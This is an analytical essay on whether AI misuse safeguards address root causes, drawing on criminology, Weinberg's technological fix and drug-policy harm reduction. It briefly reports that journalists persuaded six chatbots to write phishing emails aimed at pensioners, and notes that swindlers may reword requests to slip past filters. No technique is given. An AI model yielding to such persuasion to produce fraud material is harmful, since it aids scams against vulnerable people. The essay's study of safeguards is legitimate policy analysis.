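# Technical safeguards and root causes in preventing AI misuse

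## What are technical safeguards, and what are root causes of misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as defrauding people, writing malicious software or making sexual images of someone without consent. AI developers try to prevent it with technical safeguards, which are measures built into a model or service to stop it from helping with harm. Critics doubt that safeguards address the causes of misuse. People committed fraud long before chatbots existed, because it pays and the police seldom catch them, and a chatbot that refuses to help changes neither fact. Defenders reply that removing an easy means of causing harm can reduce it even if the motive remains. Criminologists have argued over the same question since the 1970s.

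In 2025, Reuters journalists asked six popular chatbots to write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away money or personal data) aimed at older Americans. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reported that most of the chatbots refused when the request was plainly fraudulent, but all six produced the emails after a little persuasion. The reporters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 percent clicked. All nine came from chatbots, and the reporters had picked the ones that looked most likely to work, so the figure doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what a competent swindler could have written unaided. An earlier study by Heiding found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could draw as many clicks from university students as ones written by people, so chatbots mostly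 make phishing faster and cheaper.

### From motive to harm

A click by itself causes no loss. Several steps come between one person wanting money and another person's bank account being emptied, and different people can prevent each step.

| Link | In the fraud against pensioners | Measures that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Someone wants money and expects fraud to bring it | Other ways to earn a living; breaking up the businesses that run fraud |
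| Capability | Persuasive English, a list of addresses, a fake website, an account to receive the money | Capability removal for the writing; tighter control of contact data, web addresses and bank accounts |
| Access to a tool | An account with a chatbot | Refusals, filters, identity checks, bans |
| Exposed victim | A pensioner who opens the message alone | Spam filters, warnings, fraud education |
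| Low chance of punishment | A sender abroad whom nobody can easily trace | Criminal law, cross-border policing, records that help investigators |
| Harm | Card details, and then money, leave the victim's hands | Blocked payments, refunds |

Researchers on AI policy have drawn similar chains. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one that runs from the development of a capability through its diffusion and use to an "initial harm" and a final impact. Measures on development and diffusion change what AI can do or who can get it. Later in the chain, society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. The "Misuse Chain" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is shorter: an actor needs capabilities, the misuse does harm by some route, and others respond. Neither chain has a separate link for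 why someone wants to do harm. The threat of punishment comes closest because, as Bernardi and colleagues note, the penalty follows the harm but its main effect is to deter people beforehand. So a critic who talks about motives and an engineer who talks about filters may be disagreeing less than they think, because they are looking at different parts of the chain.

The experience of Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician who clicked on one of the Reuters test emails, illustrates the distinction between initial harm and impact. The Christmas before, Gan had given his card details to a real scammer who claimed that he owed delivery fees. This was the initial harm, but his bank prevented most of the impact by blocking the $200 charge. Anderljung and Hazell point to the Fair Credit Billing Act, which gives American banks a motive to invest in security by letting cardholders dispute unauthorised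 charges above $50. Because a legal rule encouraged a technical measure here, remedies should not be sorted too quickly into shallow technical ones and deep institutional ones. AI companies face no comparable pressure in Texas, where a recent law punishes people who use AI for financial scams but leaves the providers of the tools free of liability.

The person using the AI is also not always the one with the motive for misuse. Three former forced labourers told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT in Southeast Asian scam compounds to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions. When the model refuses a request there, it is refusing a captive worker, while whoever runs the compound takes the profit and decides whether the scams continue.

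### What counts as misuse, and what as a safeguard

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They acknowledge that "harmful" is a value judgement and limit themselves to cases that most people would condemn. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, distinguishes misuse, where only the user intends the harm, from what she calls harm by design, where the developer intends it too, as when developers build apps to undress people in photographs. The distinction matters because a safeguard needs a developer who is willing to install it. Hoffmann concedes that outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, since they rarely know which model a harmful product uses.

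Developers have three main kinds of safeguard inside or around the model:

- A refusal is a trained tendency of the model to decline certain requests. As Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, explains, developers instil it by further training on sample answers to irresponsible requests and on ratings of the model's replies.
- A filter is a separate program that checks what users send or what the model returns, and blocks some of it.
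- Capability removal makes the model unable to help. Developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase what the model has learned, a technique that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, list as machine "unlearning".

Providers also limit access to vetted users, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and warn or ban the users responsible. Dave Willner, who once led OpenAI's trust and safety team, told Reuters that a request to an ordinary chatbot passes through filters before reaching a model trained to be helpful and to avoid doing harm, and that the answer then passes through more filters. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects similar measures from companies that sign it, including filtering, refusal training, continuous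 monitoring and phased access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also includes a measure outside the product, the use of AI to strengthen society's defences. The term "technical safeguard" does not cover a bank's fraud detector or a mail provider's spam filter, which are also technical but protect the victim.

Phishing is hard for all of these safeguards to stop. An appeal from a fake charity reads like an appeal from a real one, and the difference is where the money goes, which the model cannot detect. Hoffmann concludes that guardrails tight enough to stop phishing emails will probably stop legitimate emails too, and that "technical fixes alone will not eliminate misuse risks".

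### Three meanings of "root cause"

Someone who complains that safeguards ignore the root cause of fraud could mean any of three causes, which may not be the same. They could mean the earliest cause, such as a swindler's childhood or a region's poverty. They could mean a cause that many harms share, such as weak policing across borders, which helps phishers, romance swindlers and fake tax inspectors. Or they could mean the cause whose removal would prevent the most harm, which might be a routine matter such as how fast a bank releases a large transfer to a new recipient.

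The search for an earliest cause has a logical problem, because each cause can be explained by an earlier one. In a 2012 retrospective, *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?*, the criminologist Clarke recalls that this argument, made by the social scientist Barbara Wootton, delayed his work. A doctor explains a patient's diabetic symptoms by the sugar in the blood, the sugar by a failing pancreas, and so on without end. Clarke resolved the problem with a colleague's distinction between near and far causes, in which a near cause may well have the stronger effect. He also credits the political scientist James Q. Wilson with a practical objection, that theories built on causes nobody can change are of no use to policy.

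A cause shared by many harms is more promising, because one reform could reduce many of them. A root cause can then be defined as a human or institutional condition that keeps producing attempts at harm whatever tool is available, such as a motive, profit or weak enforcement. Only evidence can show whether removing such a condition would prevent more harm than removing a more immediate cause.

### Opportunity as a cause

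Criminologists debated safeguards and root causes in relation to locks and car parks decades before the same debate arose about chatbots. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) replies to critics who accused crime prevention of "neglecting the root causes of crime". It argues that they wrongly assume the most remote causes matter most. Nobody can commit a crime without the physical opportunity, but many people from broken homes never offend and many from comfortable homes do. Opportunity is therefore a necessary condition for crime, unlike any feature of a person's background, and it has "as much or more claim" to be called a root cause.

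Opportunity is necessary for crime, but that alone does not make it more important than motive. In Felson and Clarke's own account, predatory crime requires a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone whose presence would discourage the act. The offender, who supplies the motive, is as necessary as the other two conditions.

In their shoplifting example, a shop that makes theft easy draws more people into stealing and lets each thief steal more efficiently. Clarke later argued that easy opportunities can draw in even people with no previous inclination to crime, though he added that the evidence for this and his other broad claims needed strengthening. If he is right, motive is not fixed, and the first link of the chain depends partly on the later ones. A chatbot that wrote scams on request could likewise draw more people into scamming and make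 each scammer more efficient.

Clarke also suggests a way to test whether opportunity causes crime. If it does, removing it should lower the total amount of crime. If it only determines when and where crimes happen, removing it should just move them. Thieves turned to older cars when England required steering-column locks only on new ones, but in Germany, where every car had to have one, theft fell at once and stayed down. A later American case is closer to online fraud, because the offenders wanted free service rather than a joyride. Criminals were cloning mobile phones at a cost of up to $800 million a year, until the phone companies changed their systems and ended the practice. Researchers found no shift to the next most common method, obtaining service with a false identity.

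Clarke acknowledges that he and Felson never resolved the philosophy of causation. They "simply decided to assert" that opportunity was a cause, in a paper that a Home Office colleague had requested to win the police over to practical prevention. In an endnote, he admits that the displacement studies, strictly speaking, prove only that such prevention works. Whether it works is most of what matters to anyone deciding whether to install a safeguard, and removing an opportunity need not be superficial.

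A safeguard on a chatbot may not remove the opportunity, since the pensioner's inbox is still open and unguarded. The safeguard withholds one aid to the crime, and if only some companies withhold it, the situation is closer to England's than to Germany's.

### Four possible results

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse requests for scam emails more firmly, and six months later the company records half as many of these requests. This drop is consistent with four different outcomes.

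The safeguard may have resolved all or much of the harm, in which case fewer pensioners lose money, whatever tool or method the swindlers use, and the improvement lasts. The company cannot establish this from its own records. It needs data collected independently of the safeguard, such as bank losses or surveys of victims. It also needs a comparison with kinds of fraud that the safeguard does not affect, because fraud is rising anyway and a successful safeguard might only slow the growth. Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to the FBI.

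Displacement means that the blocked swindlers have moved. Felson and Clarke list five things they can change: the place, time, target, method or kind of crime. Here, they could switch to a rival chatbot, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download, run and alter) or the telephone. Evidence of displacement is a rise elsewhere that matches the fall in timing, size and the people involved. A rise alone is not enough. For example, fake £1 coins appeared after the London Underground altered its ticket machines to reject fake 50p coins, which any schoolboy could make from a 10p coin and silver foil. The £1 fakes were probably the work of different offenders, although officials concluded that they had merely shifted the problem. The new fakes took metalworking skill and equipment, turned up at stations that had not had the old ones, and never reached 3,500 a month, while the 50p fakes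 had peaked at nearly 95,000.

In masking, the visible signs of the problem shrink while the harm or its causes persist. For example, the company may record fewer fraudulent requests while the bank's losses don't fall, perhaps because swindlers have learned to word their requests so that nothing flags them. Fraud is especially prone to masking. Bengio and colleagues report that people and institutions often keep quiet about AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, and that most of the evidence comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement. Hoffmann notes that one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, depends on what journalists choose to cover. Masking and displacement can also occur together, as when a swindler switches to an open-weight model on his own computer and disappears from one company's records without appearing in anyone else's. To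 tell which has happened, an investigator has to track the offenders as well as the totals.

Finally, the safeguard may have only delayed misuse. Losses fall, then climb back once an equally capable tool without the safeguard becomes cheap. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate how quickly AI capabilities can spread. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power. Until the unguarded tool arrives, a delay and a lasting solution look identical in the data, so a short evaluation can't tell them apart. An evaluation should also check whether banks and police used the delay to make changes. If they made none, the only benefit was that losses were postponed.

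## When can a technical fix solve a social problem?

In August 1965, after police in Los Angeles treated a Black motorist harshly, people in the Watts neighbourhood rioted for a week. Two days after the riots ended, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote to President Johnson's science adviser to suggest air conditioning. Weinberg had noticed that riots tended to happen in hot weather, and he thought cooler homes might prevent them for long enough to give "more profound social changes" a chance. He soon estimated that cooling some 150,000 homes would cost $40 million. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, quotes the letters but found no written reply. Weinberg admitted that the proposal might sound cynical, but he still thought it addressed "one of the roots of the trouble", by which he meant personal discomfort,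 whereas the rioters would probably have named racism, poverty and the police.

Weinberg later generalised the suggestion into the idea of a technological fix, a device that reduces a social problem without first changing people's attitudes or behaviour.

### Why a device looks easier than persuasion

Weinberg (1966) made the full case for technical fixes in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a lecture at the Harvard Club of New York. He argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in a way that society finds unacceptable. Solving it means using laws, schooling, moral appeals and new organisations to persuade all of them to act differently, and usually to give up something they want now for a benefit that seems remote. He called this "social engineering" and found it slow and heartbreaking.

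A technical project needs far fewer decisions than a social one. After President Roosevelt decided to pursue the atomic bomb, each scientist had to decide only once whether to work on it. Success is also easier to recognise. People can tell whether a hydrogen bomb has gone off, but nobody can say when a city's air is clean enough. Weinberg therefore proposed looking for devices that appeal to human nature as it is, "with all its cupidity and crassness and indolence". AI safeguards fit this description well because a few companies can install them without their millions of users having to become more honest.

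Weinberg set two very different standards for a fix. It could eliminate the social problem, or alter it enough to make a solution "more feasible". Air conditioning in Watts could only have met the second standard. His example of poverty came closer to the first. Mass production, he argued, had created so many goods that even an unfair distribution left enough to go around, without the revolution that Marx had thought inevitable. He conceded that a fix that took a hundred years was not quick. In a mid-1970s critique that Johnston quotes, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted that safer cars and the polio vaccine were sensible fixes because they fitted values that people already held. But people also feel poor in comparison with their neighbours, and their expectations rise with their incomes, so a larger supply of goods may not solve poverty.

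### What became of his examples

Weinberg thought the intrauterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a doctor or nurse places in the womb, was "probably the most important" new fix, because a woman has to be persuaded to accept it only once, while a woman on the pill has to stay motivated every day. The Indian government was supplying five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million, but that did not happen. Weinberg had overlooked that women also had to be willing to keep the device, and many gave it up because of bleeding and pain. Clinics offered too little follow-up care, and the government turned to sterilisation, which it pursued with notorious coercion in the mid-1970s. Indian women now have about two children each, down from nearly six, but sterilisation became the country's main method of contraception and the IUD stayed marginal.

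Weinberg's case for desalination was more careful. When cities ran short of water, social engineers wanted people to waste less, and technologists built aqueducts, which Weinberg described as stealing water from someone too poor or too weak to prevent it. Desalination would supply water without moving the shortage to someone else. Extracting a thousand gallons of fresh water from the sea takes at least 3 kilowatt-hours, and Weinberg hoped that very large nuclear reactors would eventually supply power at 0.15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The minimum energy cost would then be about half a cent, while Los Angeles was paying 20 to 25 cents for the same amount of water. That left about 19 cents to cover the equipment, the pipes and the energy that a real plant wastes. He had "little doubt" that huge nuclear desalination plants would stand on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years.

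The desalination plant planned for Los Angeles was never built. The Johnson administration also passed over a larger plan for nuclear stations to desalinate water, irrigate fields and make fertiliser for whole regions. Richard Meier, a planner whose work had inspired Weinberg, warned that earlier complexes of this kind had been "dismal failures" because their designers neglected land settlement, laws, customs, education and marketing. Desalination has done better than the reactors meant to power it. Israel now gets most of its household water from the sea, mainly by using conventional electricity to force seawater through membranes. The water is still too expensive for most farming. Weinberg was right that technology could relieve a shortage without changing anyone's habits, but he picked the wrong technology and underrated the institutions needed to run it.

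The hydrogen bomb was Weinberg's boldest example. Religious leaders had urged people to love their neighbours for centuries, without much effect on war. The bomb didn't change people's motives, but it made war far riskier for the leaders who ordered it. Weinberg guessed that a leader who pressed the button would have a 50 percent chance of dying as a result. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war since, and near the end of his life Weinberg credited the bomb with the peaceful end of the Cold War. However, its effect is hard to separate from that of diplomacy, treaties and luck. Weinberg also came to think that the bomb was not enough and that attitudes would have to change too. Johnston reports that in the 1980s Weinberg suggested future generations would avoid nuclear war only if they came to regard Hiroshima with something like religious awe.

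Cigarette filters were a technical fix that plainly failed. Weinberg considered them an obviously easier remedy than persuading smokers to quit. But smokers drew harder and more often to get their nicotine, and filters made smoking seem safer than it was. The filters masked the problem by making the smoke milder while smoking continued to cause disease.

### What Weinberg conceded

Weinberg anticipated much of this. He called technological solutions "metastable", a physics term for a state that survives small disturbances but not large ones. The peace that the bomb imposed was metastable in the short term because whoever struck first had an advantage, and in the long term because poor nations would not accept their poverty forever. He also said that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another. He proposed more technology as the remedy, with civil defence to reduce the attacker's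 advantage and desalination to reduce poverty. Burns and Studer observed that he spent most of his effort on problems that earlier fixes had caused.

He was more cautious in a second version of the lecture, *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed that December. He wrote that technology had solved poverty and war only "in some limited degree", and he now called fixes "incomplete" as well as metastable. He added that the IUD addressed only part of the problem in places where people judged a man by the number of his children. He also accepted a complaint from social engineers, missing from the first version, that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action". He concluded that technology would never replace social engineering, but that it could give reformers more options and, above all, "buy time".

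This claim is more modest than the one critics usually attack him for, but a technological fix doesn't make anyone use the time it provides to address the underlying problem. Air conditioners in Watts might have kept the peace for a summer while Congress passed a housing bill, or the calm might have led Congress to delay the bill.

### Symptoms, interests and badly chosen problems

In a 1968 essay on what he called technological shortcuts, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni responded to the charge that fixes treat only symptoms. Newberry, in the encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix*, quotes his example of street lighting. Critics said that brighter streets left the motives for crime untouched and merely moved the criminals elsewhere. Etzioni replied that "no one knows" where the criminals went, and that the only certainty was that the original symptom had diminished. Even that was less certain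 than he thought. Painter and Farrington describe a 1979 federal review of 103 American lighting projects, only 15 of which had sufficiently rigorous data. Among those, as many projects reported an increase or no change in crime as reported a decrease, and the reviewers considered all 15 seriously flawed. Better trials since then have mostly found that lighting reduces crime, so Etzioni was probably right, but he had no good evidence for it in 1968.

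His second argument has held up better. Society often chooses, he wrote, "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all", because the deeper problem is intractable and people disagree about how to transform society. If so, it is unfair to compare a fix with an ideal reform that nobody is going to carry out. But the argument depends on the facts of each case, and a company with a device to sell has an incentive to say that reform is hopeless. Etzioni himself went on to examine cases in *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change* (Etzioni and Remp, 1973), which reviewed the evaluations of four shortcuts: methadone for heroin addiction, the drug Antabuse for alcoholism, breath analysers for road safety and gun control for crime.

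Arne Naess, a Norwegian philosopher, was more concerned with whom a technical fix serves. At a conference in Bucharest in 1972, he distinguished a "shallow" environmental movement, which fought only pollution and resource depletion, from a "deep" one that also questioned ways of life, economic systems and power. *Deep Ecology in Bucharest* (Anker, 2008) explains that his target was *The Limits to Growth*, a bestselling report that owed its publicity to money from an industrialist and the Volkswagen Foundation. Naess remarked that the shallow movement had many friends among the powerful. In *The Shallow and the Deep, Long-Range Ecology Movement* (1973), he wrote that if anti-pollution equipment raises the price of necessities, pollution falls but class differences grow. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) makes the more general objection that enthusiasm for technical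 fixes favours the status quo, because existing arrangements shape which solutions people consider reasonable.

Naess wanted "an exponential growth of technical skill and invention" in directions that governments were failing to support, so he was not against technology. He gave a reason to check who pays for a fix and who avoids having to change, but he did not prove that fixes always entrench the powerful. He also had no experimental evidence on whether fixes weaken support for reform, which researchers have since tested.

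In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised a newer name for the complaint, "solutionism", meaning the habit of recasting a complicated social situation as a neat problem with a computable answer. Johnston regards the software that Morozov criticised as a new form of Weinberg's fix, since an app can let people sidestep education, self-discipline or politics. Weinberg had noticed the habit too, and rather approved of it. He said in the lecture that a "crisp and beautiful technological solution" helps people to focus on a problem, and he doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available to prevent it. Morozov thought that this reversed the proper order, because the available tool determines what people treat as the problem. An AI company could make the same mistake by defining misuse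 as whatever its filter can detect.

Weinberg told his critics that social reforms, such as Marxism, also have harmful side effects, and that they go wrong more often than devices do "precisely because they get to the heart of the matter". He never counted cases on either side, so his comparison is only an impression. Johnston suspects that Weinberg's idea lasted partly because it was vague. Weinberg described a fix as a stopgap in one speech and a substitute for social science in another, and he made bolder claims to engineering graduates than to sociologists. The idea needed criteria for which problems a fix can solve before it could help anyone choose between a device and a reform.

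### Three rules from vaccines and reading

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed such criteria in *Nature* in 2008. They compared childhood vaccination with the teaching of reading. Both matter to society and both have attracted a great deal of research. Vaccination has made huge progress, while no method of teaching reading has achieved lasting dominance, and there is no compelling evidence that teaching has become more effective even over a century. The comparison led them to three rules, which Hill sets out in *Three rules for technological fixes*:

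1. The technology must "largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
2. People must be able to judge its effects by "relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists".

Under the first rule, the technology itself must contain most of what prevents the disease. A nurse can give a vaccine without understanding immunology. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* quotes the pair as saying that vaccination works despite "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". A reading method, by contrast, reaches the child through a teacher's training, a school's organisation and a government's policy, and may weaken at each stage.

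The second rule concerns agreement about whether a fix works. Doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate around a vaccine because they can all see whether it works. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives the example of polio, which struck almost 58,000 Americans in one year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. Results like these are hard to dispute, though vaccines have always had opponents. Pielke adds that success can make the rule harder to meet, since people who have never seen a case of polio have to take the benefit on trust.

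Vaccines fit the third rule because later researchers had a working vaccine to improve. People had developed it more than two centuries ago by trial and error, with some help from folk wisdom. Even the Covid vaccines, which looked like a sudden breakthrough, drew on decades of work on messenger RNA.

Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules rest on only two cases, which is thin evidence, and the recommendation they drew from the rules now looks mistaken. They concluded that research on climate change should concentrate on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, while air capture removes a negligible share of emissions. Air capture does well on the first rule because it removes the gas that causes the warming, but solar panels arguably did better on the third because manufacturers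 already had a standard product to improve. The rules therefore work better as a list of questions than as a scoring system, and a fix that satisfies them may still be too expensive to make much difference.

The rules also don't account for an opponent who adapts on purpose. A virus can mutate, but people who misuse AI deliberately look for other ways to reach their goals, so a safeguard has to keep working after they learn that it exists. This makes the first rule much harder to satisfy.

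### Blocking abuse images and blocking phishing

AI companies might use safeguards to stop an image generator from producing sexual images of children, or to stop a chatbot from writing phishing emails. Both products could combine refusals, filters and capability removal.

A safeguard against abuse images acts close to the harm. A sexual image made with a real child's face is itself an injury to the child, and it can be copied endlessly. A generator that cannot make the image prevents that injury, whatever the user's motive or wording. The link from cause to effect is therefore largely inside the device, as the first rule requires. But while a vaccine protects a child everywhere, this safeguard works only in the generator that has it, and a user can switch to an open-weight one that lacks it. The safeguard also does nothing for children whom adults abuse in person.

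A phishing email is much further from the harm, and the chatbot often cannot tell a fraudulent request from an honest one. Even a successful refusal only slows down one part of the fraud. Under the first rule, refusal is more like a reading method than a vaccine, because its effect on losses depends on what many other people do next.

The second rule separates the two cases further. Hardly anyone defends sexual images of children, and very few legitimate users lose anything when a generator blocks these images. A tester can therefore judge the safeguard by whether the prohibited image appears. Borderline cases, such as drawings and adults who look young, don't put the aim in doubt. The effect on society is harder to measure, because a rise in reports of such images may mean that offenders are making more of them, or only that companies are searching more thoroughly.

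For phishing, people can disagree even about what to count. A company can count refusals, but that total will include requests from charities, marketers and the security firms that send employees fake phishing emails as training. Money stolen is a better measure, but it also reflects what banks and the police do. A charity and a fraud investigator may also disagree about how many honest requests a company should refuse to stop one dishonest one, and no measurement will settle that disagreement.

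On the third rule, the makers of image generators have existing tools to build on. For well over a decade, online services have compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and developers can use the same technique to remove such images from their training data. Its main weakness is that newly generated images have no fingerprint on file. To catch those, companies need classifiers, programs that estimate whether a picture is sexual and whether it shows a child, and these make mistakes. Testing is also difficult, because in many countries producing the material is a crime even for a well-meaning tester. Still, engineers can improve the existing tools step by step.

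No comparable core exists for recognising a swindler's intention in an ordinary request. One does exist for stopping fraudulent email before it reaches the victim, where mail providers have spent decades improving spam filters and checks on who sent a message. Security keys fit the rules even better. They are small devices that log a user in only at the genuine web address, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse, however persuasive the email was. Like a vaccine, they protect the potential victim, wherever the email came from. They can't help someone whom a swindler talks into reading out a card number or sending money. The bank is better placed to intervene in those cases.

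When a problem does not meet the rules, Sarewitz advises policymakers not to promise quick success and to describe the research as exploratory, with a significant chance of failure. An AI company that followed this advice could commit to keeping abuse images out of its own products and let outsiders hold it to that commitment, but it would describe its work on refusing phishing requests as an attempt to make fraud slower and more expensive.

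## Is blocking misuse a form of harm reduction?

An AI company that refuses phishing requests to make fraud slower and more expensive might call this harm reduction, since the refusal aims only to reduce damage, not to change the swindler's motive. The term comes from drug policy, where it has a narrower meaning. The difference matters because researchers have studied harm reduction for decades, and a company can rely on their evidence only if its safeguards work in a similar way.

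### What harm reduction accepts

Harm reduction means lowering the damage a behaviour does without requiring people to stop it. *Harm Reduction Interventions Aim To Reduce The Negative Effects Of Health Behaviors*, from Drug Policy Facts, quotes Hawk and colleagues, who trace the idea to clinics that supplied addicts with narcotics in the early 1900s. It became prominent in the 1970s and 1980s as a response to hepatitis B and HIV. Its supporters distinguish drug use from the harm it can cause. A heroin user with a clean needle still uses heroin but is much less likely to catch HIV, so a needle programme can succeed even if nobody quits.

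Switzerland adopted harm reduction early. In the 1980s, open drug scenes grew in its larger cities, including one in a park in central Zurich, and HIV spread among people who injected drugs. *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?* (Armendariz, 2026) describes the federal government's response in 1991, a policy that combined prevention, treatment, law enforcement and harm reduction. The police kept arresting dealers while nurses handed out syringes, because the two measures had different aims.

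| Approach | What it tries to change | Example | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting supply | How easily people can get the drug | Seizures, checks on prescriptions | Less of the drug on sale, or a higher price |
| Treating demand | The need or wish to take it | Counselling, medication for addiction | Fewer people using |
| Harm reduction | The damage that use does | Clean syringes, overdose antidotes | Fewer infections and deaths |

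Some forms of harm reduction also treat demand. One example is methadone, an opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin, which Hawk and colleagues count as harm reduction. NNPHI's *Harm Reduction and Equity Scoping Review* (2023) links methadone and a similar medicine, buprenorphine, to less illicit opioid use and to roughly half the death rate among people with an opioid addiction, most of whom receive neither medicine.

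### Consumption rooms and syringe exchanges

A drug consumption room is a supervised place where people take drugs they bought elsewhere. Staff provide clean equipment and step in when someone overdoses. Bern opened the world's first in 1986, and other Swiss cities followed over the next three decades.

Armendariz used the staggered openings as a natural experiment, with records of every inpatient hospital stay in Switzerland from 1998 to 2022. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in drug-related hospital stays near a new room with the change over the same years in places without one. Within 5 kilometres of a new room, the rate of such stays fell by about 35 percent. Fatal cases also fell by 35 percent, while admissions for narcotics poisoning rose by a similar amount. Armendariz attributes the rise to people surviving overdoses that would otherwise have killed them.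 Someone who looked only at poisoning admissions would have concluded that the rooms were making things worse.

The evidence is limited because only five cities opened their first room during the period, the newer rooms had smaller effects or were even followed by increases, and the estimates for HIV and hepatitis are imprecise. Hospital records also exclude people who die before they are admitted. Still, this evidence is better than most earlier research, much of which relied on before-and-after comparisons or users' self-reports. The rooms admit only adults who are already addicted, which makes them less likely to draw new people into drug use.

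Syringe exchanges have a longer record and are more disputed. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs* quotes the prevailing public health view that nearly 30 years of research show the exchanges reduce infections without increasing drug use or crime. Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, found that recent openings in the United States reduced HIV rates by up to 18.2 percent but increased deaths from opioids. Siegel (2022), in a hostile response titled *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?*, gives the increase as 21.6 percent. The increase in deaths was largest in rural counties and in places that opened an exchange after fentanyl, a very potent opioid, had arrived.

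Counties may open needle exchanges because injection drug use is already getting worse, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. But Packham's result could still be right, because a clean needle prevents infection without changing the strength of the drug.

### Does naloxone encourage riskier use?

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if given quickly enough, and by mid-2017 every American state had made it easier to obtain. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) asked whether this easier access led people to take more opioids. Economists use the term moral hazard when people take greater risks because something protects them from the consequences. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that seat belts encouraged reckless driving in the same way, although later research found that this effect was small compared with the lives that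 seat belts saved.

Doleac and Mukherjee compared cities before and after their states passed naloxone laws, controlling for existing trends and other opioid policies. After the laws took effect, opioid-related emergency visits rose by 15 percent and opioid-related theft by 30 percent. Deaths did not change on average, but they rose by 14 percent in the Midwest. They concluded that riskier opioid use had cancelled out the lives saved.

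Doleac and Mukherjee acknowledged that their data could not separate increased recklessness from a simpler explanation, that people saved by naloxone may go on using drugs as before and may overdose again. Greene, a health care writer, reports another objection, that emergency visits should rise because people are supposed to go to hospital after receiving naloxone. Visits were also rising as states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Doleac and Mukherjee reanalysed parts of the data and stood by their conclusions.

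Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, instead linked the naloxone laws to 9 to 11 percent fewer opioid deaths and found no increase in recreational use of painkillers. Their data ended in 2014, before many of the laws took effect, while Doleac and Mukherjee had an extra year and monthly figures for cities and counties. Both teams used the date of a law as a stand-in for the amount of naloxone in circulation. According to VICE News, Frank and colleagues looked at sales of the drug and found that higher sales were associated with fewer deaths.

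The most damaging reply was *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, in which Alexeev (2026) tried to reproduce the results. Alexeev could not verify where the Google search data came from, found wrong dates for some of the laws and judged the statistical tests invalid. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found that the laws had no effect on emergency admissions for opioids. Alexeev calls the new estimate "a very precise zero" in *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to harm reduction.

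Interviews with drug users give some reason to expect little moral hazard. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, a small interview study, everyone who had received naloxone described violent withdrawal symptoms, and one man said the pain was the worst he had ever felt. All the participants said that having naloxone available did not lead them to take more risks, though they thought it might lead other people to. Self-reports are weak evidence, but together with Alexeev's correction they leave the moral hazard claim without much support. Alexeev's estimate is of hospital admissions, so it does not show how many lives the laws saved.

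Doleac and Mukherjee softened their conclusion in the journal version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022). There they give naloxone "a clear and important role" but doubt that it can do enough without complementary efforts. Those on the other side of the dispute can agree with this, since naloxone doesn't treat addiction.

### Why a refusal is closer to supply restriction

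In drug policy, the closest equivalent to a chatbot declining to write a phishing email is a pharmacist turning away a customer with a suspicious prescription. Both withhold what someone asks for, unlike a syringe exchange, which supplies it.

Harm reduction makes an activity less harmful when people carry on with it, as clean syringes make a heroin user's next injection safer. Refusals don't do this, because if a fraudster refused by one chatbot succeeds with another, the pensioner he defrauds loses just as much money. A defender of the label could reply that refusals fit the definition because they lower the damage without changing the motive. But seizing heroin at the border does the same, and a term that covers both seizures and clean syringes is too broad to be useful.

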